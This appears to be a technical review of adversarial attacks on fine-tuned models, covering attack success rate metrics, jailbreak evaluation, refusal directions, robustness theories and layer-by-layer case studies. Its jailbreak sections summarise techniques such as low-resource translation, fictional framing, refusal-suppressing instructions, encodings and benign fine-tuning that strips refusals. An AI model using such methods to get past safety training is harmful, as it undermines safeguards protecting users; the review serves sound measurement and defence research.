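# Adversarial robustness of fine-tuned models and the interpretability of their attack success

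## Fine-tuned models, adversarial attacks and explanation methods

Fine-tuning trains an already trained machine-learning model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a particular task or behaviour. Most models in everyday use have been fine-tuned. For example, a company might train a general language model on a few thousand labelled customer reviews, or a laboratory might take a model that only continues text and train it to hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone designs an input to make it fail, and fine-tuned models often have little of it. To find out why, researchers look for the parts of an input that drove the output and record the numbers the network computes in producing it. This work can explain an attack that has already succeeded, but it is harder to determine whether it can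 also predict which fine-tuned models will be vulnerable.

### Fine-tuning and its products

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, most of which multiply what they receive by matrices of adjustable numbers called weights. Full fine-tuning starts from the trained weights $\Phi_0$ and can change all of them, producing $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. The change $\Delta\Phi$ contains as many numbers as the model itself, which for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, means 175 billion for each new task. Training only the last layer needs far fewer resources. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the network computes the same internal features as before, and only the rule that turns those features into a label changes.

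Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reaches every layer it is applied to at a small fraction of the full cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and trained a correction made of two thin matrices, $B$ (size $d \times r$) and $A$ (size $r \times k$). For an input $x$ the layer then computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx, \qquad r \ll \min(d,k).$$

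With $d = k = 12{,}288$, the width of GPT-3, a full update of one such matrix has about 151 million trainable parameters, while LoRA with $r = 4$ has 98,304. Since $B$ starts at zero, training begins at the original model. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and later subtract it to recover the original weights.

LoRA and full fine-tuning often reach the same accuracy but produce different weights. In experiments, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets of typical post-training size, provided a few details were right. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA introduces strong new directions in the weight matrices ("intruder dimensions") that are unlike any in the original matrix, while full fine-tuning does not. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes this finding as widely replicated. Two models can therefore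 share a starting point and a test score but differ internally, so a robustness result for one method should not be assumed to hold for the other without a test.

Fine-tuning starts from an upstream model and produces a downstream model, which can itself be fine-tuned, forming a chain. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) mapped these relations among 45,688 text classifiers on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. About 65% had an identifiable upstream model. Of the chains, 96% consisted of two models, and ten popular upstream models accounted for 31% of the upstream-downstream pairs. One of the models studied, FinBERT, judges the sentiment of financial text, and other developers had fine-tuned it for cryptocurrency news and for statements about corporate responsibility. Their models may have inherited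 any weaknesses in FinBERT.

### Attacks on classifiers and on chat models

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model which handled the original correctly now errs. For images, "slightly" has an exact meaning. Following Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, let a classifier give each class $k$ a score $g_k$, and let it assign the image $x$ correctly to class $c$. A second image $z$ is adversarial if

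$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon.$$

The distance $d$ is commonly the largest change to any single pixel value. A standard budget on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, is $\epsilon = 8/255$. This allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, which people rarely notice.

Finding such an image is an optimisation problem. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to make a loss $L$ small, where $L$ measures how badly the prediction fits the true label $y$. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the same loss large:

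$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this approximately. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the permitted set if the step went too far, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

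Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the move back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture was a useful guide to what a properly executed PGD run can do, but many published runs were not properly executed, as discussed below.

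Words are discrete, so an attack cannot change a text by an arbitrarily small amount. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) replaced the distance limit with a minimum similarity. The altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$ must change the prediction, $F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X)$, while satisfying $\mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$, where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a separate similarity measure. Their attack, TextFooler, ranks words by their influence on the prediction and replaces influential ones with close synonyms until the label changes. It needs only the model's output scores, not its weights. On BERT, Google's 2018 language model, fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing an average of 6.1% of the words.

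A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained chat model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The output is free text with no true label to compare it with, so a judge has to decide whether the model complied. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the procedure in three parts: a set of harmful requests, a transformation that turns each request into an attack prompt, and a judge that scores each response 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Transformations include translation into a language with little training data, fictional framing, persuasion, automated rewording, and a gradient-guided search, closely related to PGD, for a string of characters to append.

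### Attack success rate

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, but the details vary. For classifiers, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, give the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq y\big],$$

in which $C$ contains only the inputs that the model got right before the attack. Take 100 inputs. The model classifies 90 correctly and the attack flips 45 of those. ASR is 45/90, or 50%. Accuracy under attack is 45/100, or 45%. In general, accuracy under attack equals ordinary accuracy times (1 − ASR). *SoundBreak* (2026), on audio attacks against models that also take in video and text, uses the same definition.

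Other studies use the same name for different quantities. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts accuracy under attack from ordinary accuracy, which here gives 45 points. Qin and colleagues count every altered input that the model gets wrong, including those it got wrong before the attack, which gives 55% if the ten original errors remain.

The choice of formula can determine whether fine-tuning appears to have left a model's robustness unchanged, improved it or damaged it. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the model's accuracy on these 100 inputs from 90% to 70%, and that the attack still flips exactly half of the correct predictions. Under the usual formula, ASR stays at 50%. If ASR is instead the drop in accuracy under attack, it falls from 45 points to 35. If it is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong under attack, it rises from 55% to 65%.

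For jailbreaks the denominator is normally the number of harmful requests, and the trouble lies in the number of tries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates the average success over all attempts from the share of requests on which any of $N$ attempts succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the any-of-$K$ version as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t \leq K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big],$$

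with $q_i$ the request, $y_{it}$ the response on try $t$, and $J$ the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack at all.

### Why the rates do not compare

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack and the scoring method as well as the model. Croce and Hein tested one published image classifier, 93.52% accurate on unaltered images, with four attacks under the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 89.48% under a version of PGD that maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, to 35.82% under a random search that uses no gradients, and to zero under the other two. The same network's ASR is therefore 4%, 62% or 100%, depending on the attack. One cause they identify is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss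 vanishes when a network is almost certain of its answer, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. When they divided another network's output scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, PGD regained much of its effectiveness. Fine-tuning can easily alter a model's confidence, so a lower PGD success rate afterwards might reflect only that change and not greater robustness.

An attack that edits text may change its meaning, and so its correct label. Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the true label stayed the same and a detector missed the edit. By this measure, TextFooler's attack success rate against GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 94.9% to 6%. The drop exaggerates how inflated the original rate was, because they had trained the detector on TextFooler's own output. Still, based on GPT-4's labels,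 three of their five attacks changed the true label about 40% of the time. They estimated GPT-4's error rate on this task at 10–20%.

For chat models, the measured success of an attack also depends on the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues report the largest gap between judges for translation attacks, which they ran on 50 requests and three models (150 cases). They counted 144 successes (96.0%) when they checked for refusal phrases, but only 4 (2.7%) when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. They also read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The number of tries affected the results too. Rewording had a higher success rate than a fictional-scenario attack in one set-up (64% against 32%), but a lower one (16% against 66%) after a change in the number of responses and parallel searches each could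 use. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of 0.89 against 0.31 in which the higher-scoring method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the other had one.

A single fixed judge does not solve this. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for one try per request, the expected measurement is

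$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have $\alpha = 0.5$ and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16) and 0.60 (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30). This matters here because fine-tuning changes how a model writes. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) notes that small models sometimes gave answers unrelated to the prompt, and that phrase-matching scored these as successes. A model that fine-tuning has made less coherent would look easier to jailbreak for the same reason. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that ASR also shifts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the chat template, which marks who is speaking. Comparing an upstream and a downstream model requires holding all of this fixed and checking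 the judge on each model separately.

### Activations, attribution maps, probes and directions

Tools for inspecting a model's internals start from activations, the numbers that a layer produces for a given input. The input is $h_0(x) = x$, and the output of layer $\ell$ is $h_\ell(x) = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}(x))$. In a large language model, $h_\ell(x)$ is a list of several thousand numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Some researchers reduce each layer's list to one number per input, giving an activation profile, and look for the layer at which an attacked image diverges from the original.

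An attribution map ignores the layers and gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. In its simplest form it is a gradient. With $f_c(x)$ the probability that the model gives class $c$, the map is

$$w_c = \nabla_x f_c(x_0), \qquad f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w_c^\top(x - x_0),$$

and a large entry marks a pixel where a small change would move the prediction a lot. Raw gradients are noisy. Integrated gradients average them along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x^b$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

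$$a_i = (x_i - x^b_i)\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\Big(x^b + \tfrac{d}{D}(x - x^b)\Big).$$

The scores then add up, approximately, to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline.

Attribution and attack methods are closely related. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that $w_c$ also gives an attack, because moving the input along $-w_c$ is locally the most effective way to lower the model's confidence in class $c$. A single step of PGD on the cross-entropy loss takes the sign of that same vector. TextFooler's word ranking is also an attribution map, since it scores each word by how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. Agreement between a gradient map and a gradient attack is therefore partly a result of how they are computed, which makes it weak evidence about why one model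 is more vulnerable than another.

A linear probe asks whether activations contain a given piece of information. It is a small classifier trained on one layer's output while the model stays frozen:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w^\top h_\ell(x) + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the training labels might be "the jailbreak worked" and "the jailbreak failed". Probes succeed rather too easily. With 4,000 activations per prompt and 500 prompts, some choice of $w$ and $b$ will almost always separate any labelling whatever, random ones included, so only accuracy on fresh prompts counts.

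The difference-in-means direction needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of one group of inputs, $Q$, from that of another, $P$:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q} h_\ell(x).$$

If $P$ holds requests that a chat model refuses and $Q$ requests that it answers, $r_\ell$ is the refusal direction, and $r_\ell^\top h_\ell(x)/\lVert r_\ell\rVert$ measures how far a new prompt lies along it. The two groups need careful matching, because if the refused requests are all about weapons and the answered ones all about cooking, the direction will capture the topic as well as the refusal. A probe has the same weakness. Neither method shows that the model uses the feature it identifies, so some experimenters add the direction to the activations, or remove it, and observe how the model's behavior changes.

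### Explaining a success and predicting one

Researchers use these tools for three tasks, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Post-hoc explanation starts with an attack that is known to have worked. The researcher compares the attacked input with the original and might report, for example, that their activations separate at the ninth layer. This may accurately describe what happened, but the same separation may also occur in attacks that failed. Unless the researcher has examined those too, the comparison is little help in explaining what made the attack likely to succeed.

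Input-level prediction forecasts whether a particular input will lead to a successful attack on a given model. The forecast may use the unaltered input, to find the images or sentences easiest to attack, or it may use a finished jailbreak prompt before the model has replied. Each input counts as one data point, and researchers test the predictor on inputs they did not use to build it.

Model-level prediction uses something measured before the attack, such as the fine-tuning data or the distance that activations moved during training, to predict which of several models will have the higher ASR. Each model counts as one case, so twenty models under a thousand attacks each yield 20,000 records but only twenty independent cases, and fewer if several share an upstream model. Qin and colleagues ran six attacks on four datasets against ten upstream–downstream pairs, three of which start from FinBERT.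 This gives 240 measured differences but only ten cases. Such small samples increase the risk of false discoveries. Across ten models, a correlation of 0.63 passes the 5% significance threshold, and out of fifty measures unrelated to robustness, two or three would pass it by chance.

Success at predicting which inputs will defeat a model does not imply success at predicting which models are safer, or vice versa. Suppose an attack defeats model A on 20% of inputs and model B on 60%. A probe could rank the inputs perfectly within each model but give both models the same average score, so its averages would not show which model is safer. Conversely, if larger models resisted attack better, model size would help rank models but would not help identify which prompts are dangerous for a given model.

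Because the unit of model-level prediction is the model, the predictor has to be tested on models, or on fine-tuning datasets, that were not in its training data. Holding out a random fifth of the 20,000 records is not enough, because every model would then appear in both the training and test sets, and a predictor could score well by memorising which models are weak. The predictor should also beat simple baselines, such as assuming that the downstream model is exactly as vulnerable as its upstream model.

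## Theories of why fine-tuning could make a model easier to attack

Researchers developed the main theories of adversarial vulnerability for models trained from scratch and later applied them to fine-tuning. For image classifiers, the most influential theory attributes vulnerability to patterns in the training data. For chat models, the usual explanation is that safety training conflicts with the model's other training or covers a narrower range of inputs. Both give reasons to expect fine-tuning to change a model's vulnerability, but neither shows whether it raises or lowers it. One published attempt to derive the direction contains an error.

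### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0}_{\text{useful}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0}_{\text{robust}}$$

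A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong one. In photographs, such features look like noise to people. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier learns these features along with recognizable ones such as ears and tails. An attacker can then alter the non-robust features to change the prediction without changing anything a person would notice.

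To show that these features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image as that class. Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs. When the new classes were chosen at random, the classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. In a second version, they always replaced each original class with the same wrong one, and accuracy was still 43.7%. This second result is stronger evidence despite the lower accuracy, because the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label, so learning from it would have reduced the classifier's score.

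The theory also implies a limit on attribution maps. If a prediction depends partly on patterns that people cannot recognise, a map showing only recognisable parts of the image omits some of what drove the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such models cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute how much non-robust features explain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they trained networks on images that contained only non-robust features, using one method that learns from labels and three self-supervised methods, which learn without them (for instance by filling in hidden patches). On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods reached 31% of the accuracy it had with raw images, compared with 79% when the images contained only robust features. Li, Wang and colleagues regard non-robust features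 as shortcuts specific to learning from labels. If so, a model pre-trained without labels might acquire many of them only during fine-tuning on a labelled task. However, the self-supervised networks were easy to attack even when trained on robust features alone, so the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that models are vulnerable because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If a feature overlaps 400 others by 0.05 each, an attacker who raises each of the 400 by 0.05 raises that feature by $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 1$. In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and that adversarial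 training (training on attacked inputs) reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to measure superposition indirectly. Under this theory, fine-tuning would make a model easier to attack if it added features to the same space, and harder to attack if it removed old ones.

### The weak-feature model

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, put the conflict between useful and robust features into a model simple enough to solve by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One reliable feature, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and otherwise equals its opposite. Another $d$ features are weak, each following a normal distribution whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

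$$x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

With $d = 100$ and $\eta = 0.233$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 59% of the time. The average of all 100 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Its mean is therefore 2.33 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99% of the time. A classifier that uses this average and ignores $x_1$ is therefore more accurate than one that uses $x_1$ alone.

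If an attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta = 0.466$ against the label, the mean of the average moves from 0.233 on the correct side to 0.233 on the wrong side, and accuracy drops from 99% to about 1%. This shift is less than half of each feature's ordinary spread. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta = 0.0233$ would give the same 99% accuracy before the attack, and a shift of less than 0.05 would reduce it to about 1%.

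A cleverer classifier cannot escape this. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for these data, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

under the attack. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate can keep at most 19%. The reasoning is as follows. In 5% of unaltered inputs, $x_1$ points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs can err on at most a fifth of these, so it sides with the weak features at least four times in five. The attack takes the other 95% of inputs, where $x_1$ is right, and makes their weak features point the wrong way. They now look exactly like the 5%, and the classifier again sides with the weak features at least four times in five. This time it is wrong, which leaves at most $0.2 \times 95\% = 19\%$.

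More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data distribution. Adversarial training makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on unattacked inputs. In this model, it produces a classifier that relies on $x_1$ and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

### Extending the model to fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, hypothesise that features learned in pre-training are relatively robust to attacks on the downstream task, and that a model takes up non-robust features as it fits the downstream data. To support this they adapt the weak-feature model. The upstream classifier gives each of the $d$ weak features a weight of $1/d$, and fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of them. The downstream classifier then takes the sign of

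$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i .$$

They assign this total a mean of $(d+k)\eta/d$ towards the label and a variance of $(d+k)/d^2$. For 99% accuracy the mean must be 2.33 standard deviations from zero, which gives

$$\eta \geq \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}.$$

According to this bound, a model can rely on weaker features when fine-tuning updates more weights. Li and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning, where $k = d$, leads a model to combine many features that each barely correlate with the label, and that this makes it more vulnerable to attack.

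The variance is wrong. Variances add only when two sums are uncorrelated, and here the second sum reuses $k$ of the features in the first. Those $k$ features have a weight of $2/d$ and the remaining $d-k$ have a weight of $1/d$, so the variance is $(4k + d - k)/d^2 = (d+3k)/d^2$. The bound becomes

$$\eta \geq 2.33\,\frac{\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}.$$

For $d = 100$, the two bounds require these values of $\eta$:

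| Weights updated ($k$) | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| 50 | 0.190 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.233 |

The correction removes the supposed effect of updating more weights. At $k = d$, the corrected bound returns to $2.33/\sqrt{d}$, its value before fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning in this model doubles every weight, which changes no decisions. For intermediate $k$, the required $\eta$ is at most 6% higher, because uneven weights cancel noise slightly less well.

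The argument fails even with the variance corrected, because $\eta$ is a property of the data, which fine-tuning does not change. For any fixed $\eta$, shifting each weak feature by $2\eta$ reverses the mean of the total for every value of $k$, so a classifier that was 99% accurate falls to 1%, before or after fine-tuning. A more serious problem is that neither the upstream weights nor the update involves $x_1$, so the derivation cannot represent the hypothesized move from robust to non-robust features.

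A small change to the example makes it represent the hypothesis. Suppose the upstream classifier takes the sign of $x_1$ plus the average of the 100 weak features. It is 95% accurate, and remains so under the attack, even if the attacker also shifts $x_1$ by 0.466. Suppose fine-tuning then reduces the weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 0.063, the most accurate setting for these data. Ordinary accuracy rises to 99.6%, while accuracy under attack falls to about 2%. So the hypothesis is coherent, and fine-tuning for accuracy can destroy robustness. But fine-tuning would make the classifier more robust if most of its weight started on the weak features and those features no longer predicted the label in the downstream data. Whether robustness rises or falls depends on the upstream weights and the downstream data, and the number of updated weights does not determine it.

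Even after the correction, having more weak features (a larger $d$) means that each one can be weaker, so a smaller attack can succeed. Li and colleagues interpret $d$ as a measure of how complex the downstream task is, but this interpretation is not part of the mathematics. Their measurements on 231 fine-tuned image models do not depend on the derivation. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can learn features from upstream and downstream data at the same time, which makes it hard to tell when it acquired a given non-robust feature.

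### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The weak-feature model concerns classification errors, but a jailbroken chat model may understand the request correctly. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training, a form of fine-tuning, fails to prevent jailbreaks.

One theory is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to produce likely text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing unlikely text. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. These worked on 8 of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. When they inverted the instructions, the attack worked on none of the requests.

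The other is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can often understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered. One attack that used an unusual encoding succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of those to the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. The lower rate had little to do with safety training, since 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear, mostly because it could not decode the requests.

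Those systems are out of date, but researchers still use the two hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but describes the reasons for safety failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques. But combined attacks are poor evidence for one hypothesis over the other, because adding techniques can also add instructions that compete with refusal. The most successful combinations in Wei and colleagues' tests included techniques based on both hypotheses.

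Each hypothesis suggests a way that further fine-tuning could make a chat model easier to attack. Training on thousands of examples in which the model always answers could strengthen its tendency to comply relative to its tendency to refuse. Training in a new language or format could help the model understand more requests without teaching it to refuse the harmful ones. Fine-tuning on well-chosen refusals should have the opposite effect in both cases.

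### What the hypotheses predict about activations

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models they attacked, and they describe their confirmation as indirect, but the hypotheses suggest different activations. If objectives compete, the activations for a successful jailbreak should still represent the request as harmful, but the signal for compliance should outweigh the one for refusal in later layers. If safety training has failed to generalise, the activations should contain the request's content, since the model can answer it, but should lie close to those for harmless requests along the refusal direction. Later experiments on synthetic data test such differences under controlled conditions.

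Fine-tuned models provide some evidence of competition between refusal and compliance. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safety-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words, then compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

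Competing objectives would produce this pattern. However, the requests had no jailbreak attached, so the result concerns the loss of refusal in general. The objectives also competed in the model's output but may not have competed during training. Guo and colleagues found that the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety did about as much damage as those that conflicted least or a random selection.

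Actual jailbreaks fit the simple version less well. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that effective jailbreaks made prompts look less harmful in the activations of most of the models it studied. The paper left out two kinds of encoded request, which are among the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation, but it included several attacks that Wei and colleagues had built on competing objectives. The attacks built on competing objectives also seem to weaken the harmfulness signal, not just outweigh it. A single jailbreak may therefore work in both ways, and a weak harmfulness signal does not identify which hypothesis is correct.

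### From a theorem to a particular model

A theorem can prove that fine-tuning must cause harm under certain conditions, but someone then has to check whether the model in question meets them. These conditions can be narrow. With $p = 0.95$, the bound of Tsipras and colleagues limits accuracy under attack only for classifiers that are more than about 94.7% accurate on ordinary inputs, because below that the formula gives a ceiling above 100%. Real photographs also have no single reliable feature from which to determine $p$.

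Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theorem about fine-tuning chat models. It has three conditions. Safe behaviour must depend strongly on a small set of directions in the space of weights. Fine-tuning must at first move the weights almost at right angles to those directions. And the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path towards them, with a strength of at least $\gamma$. After training time $t$, the weights have then moved into the sensitive directions by about $\gamma t^2/2$, in units scaled by their effect on behaviour. Since the damage grows with the square of that movement, it is roughly

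$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8},$$

so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This would explain why a model can seem safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

The two stated bounds are not enough to justify the step to the fourth power. The bound on damage has an error proportional to the cube of the total distance moved. Early in training that distance grows in proportion to $t$, so the error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The main proof also assumes that the upstream model already behaves exactly as its developers intended, although Springer and colleagues state that weaker conditions suffice.

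Even if the theorem holds, applying it to a particular model requires a value for $\gamma$, which the paper describes as computationally prohibitive to obtain. The paper instead uses a simpler score that measures how much the weight changes overlap with the sensitive directions. In two small chat models, the score largely separated harmful from harmless datasets after full fine-tuning, but it showed no clear relation to harm after LoRA. Calculating the score also requires the actual weight changes, so the developer must fine-tune the model first.

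The theorem defines damage as a drop in the log-probability of the intended responses, which is different from an attack success rate. A model could assign less probability to one wording of a refusal but still refuse in other words. It could also refuse every plain request but still comply with a jailbreak. To predict attack success from the theoretical damage, researchers would have to measure both on a range of fine-tuned models.

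## Case studies that follow an attack through an image classifier's layers

The best-known post-hoc explanations of attacks on image classifiers are case studies that compare an original image with its altered version layer by layer and explain a handful of errors in detail. Larger studies published since 2025 confirm that attacked images often diverge abruptly from the originals. They also suggest that the vulnerability often originates in a different layer from the one where the divergence becomes obvious.

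### How an activation profile works

Because an activation profile has one number per layer, it can show an image's passage through the network as a line on a chart. Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, built a visual tool around this idea. The user selects a sequence of layers and runs about two thousand ordinary images through the network, recording every selected layer's output. For each layer, a method called UMAP then assigns each image a position on a line. UMAP compresses high-dimensional data into a few dimensions (here one) while trying to keep near neighbours together. With $t$ layers, the profile of an image $x$ is

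$$p(x) = [p_1(x), p_2(x), \dots, p_t(x)],$$

where $p_i(x)$ and $p_i(x')$ should be close if layer $i$ responds to $x$ and $x'$ in similar ways.

UMAP orders groups arbitrarily. If it were run separately on each layer, it might place the pandas at the top in one layer and at the bottom in the next, and every panda's line would swing across the chart for no reason. Cantareira and colleagues prevent this with an alignment constraint that keeps each group in roughly the same position from layer to layer.

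The tool draws each layer as a vertical axis and each image as a line connecting its positions on those axes. The ordinary images form a background coloured by class, and the original and attacked images appear as two black lines. These usually start close together. The diverging point is the layer where they separate sharply and the attacked image moves towards examples of the wrong class.

The user then opens that layer and compares how its units respond to the two images. In a convolutional network, a unit is a filter that the network applies across the whole image, and its output is a map of where one pattern occurs. For each unit, the tool subtracts one image's output from the other's, and it highlights the largest differences. It also generates an artificial picture that strongly activates a chosen unit, which suggests what pattern the unit detects.

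### A "0" classified as a "9"

For their first case, Cantareira and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had four convolutional layers, with 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, and reached 99% accuracy. They used 2,000 training images as the background and attacked each one with 100 steps of PGD, after which the network classified only 1.6% correctly. They then followed one of these images, a "0" that the network classified as a "9" after the attack.

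The two lines stay close together through the second convolutional layer and separate before the third. By the fourth, the altered image is among the ordinary nines. Only one of the eight units in the second layer had a clearly different peak activation for the two images, but many units in the third layer did. Units that detect vertical strokes responded more strongly on the right of the altered image, where a "9" has its stem, and units that detect curves responded less at the lower left, where a "0" is round.

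Cantareira and colleagues then compared the change in each unit with the average difference between ordinary nines and zeros. In units 0, 11, 13 and 14 of the third layer, the attack changed the activation in the same way as a real change of digit would. These were not the units most active for either class. Units 5, 6 and 7 also changed a lot, but their changes did not follow the class difference and had no apparent effect on the error. Ranking units by size of change would therefore have included several that seem irrelevant.

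The comparison does not show that the four matching units caused the error. If the changes had been random, about half of the 16 units would still have moved in the direction of the class difference, so agreement in four of them is weak evidence. Cantareira and colleagues did not reset the four units to their original values to see whether the "0" came back. They acknowledge that the units with the greatest differences may not be responsible for the classification.

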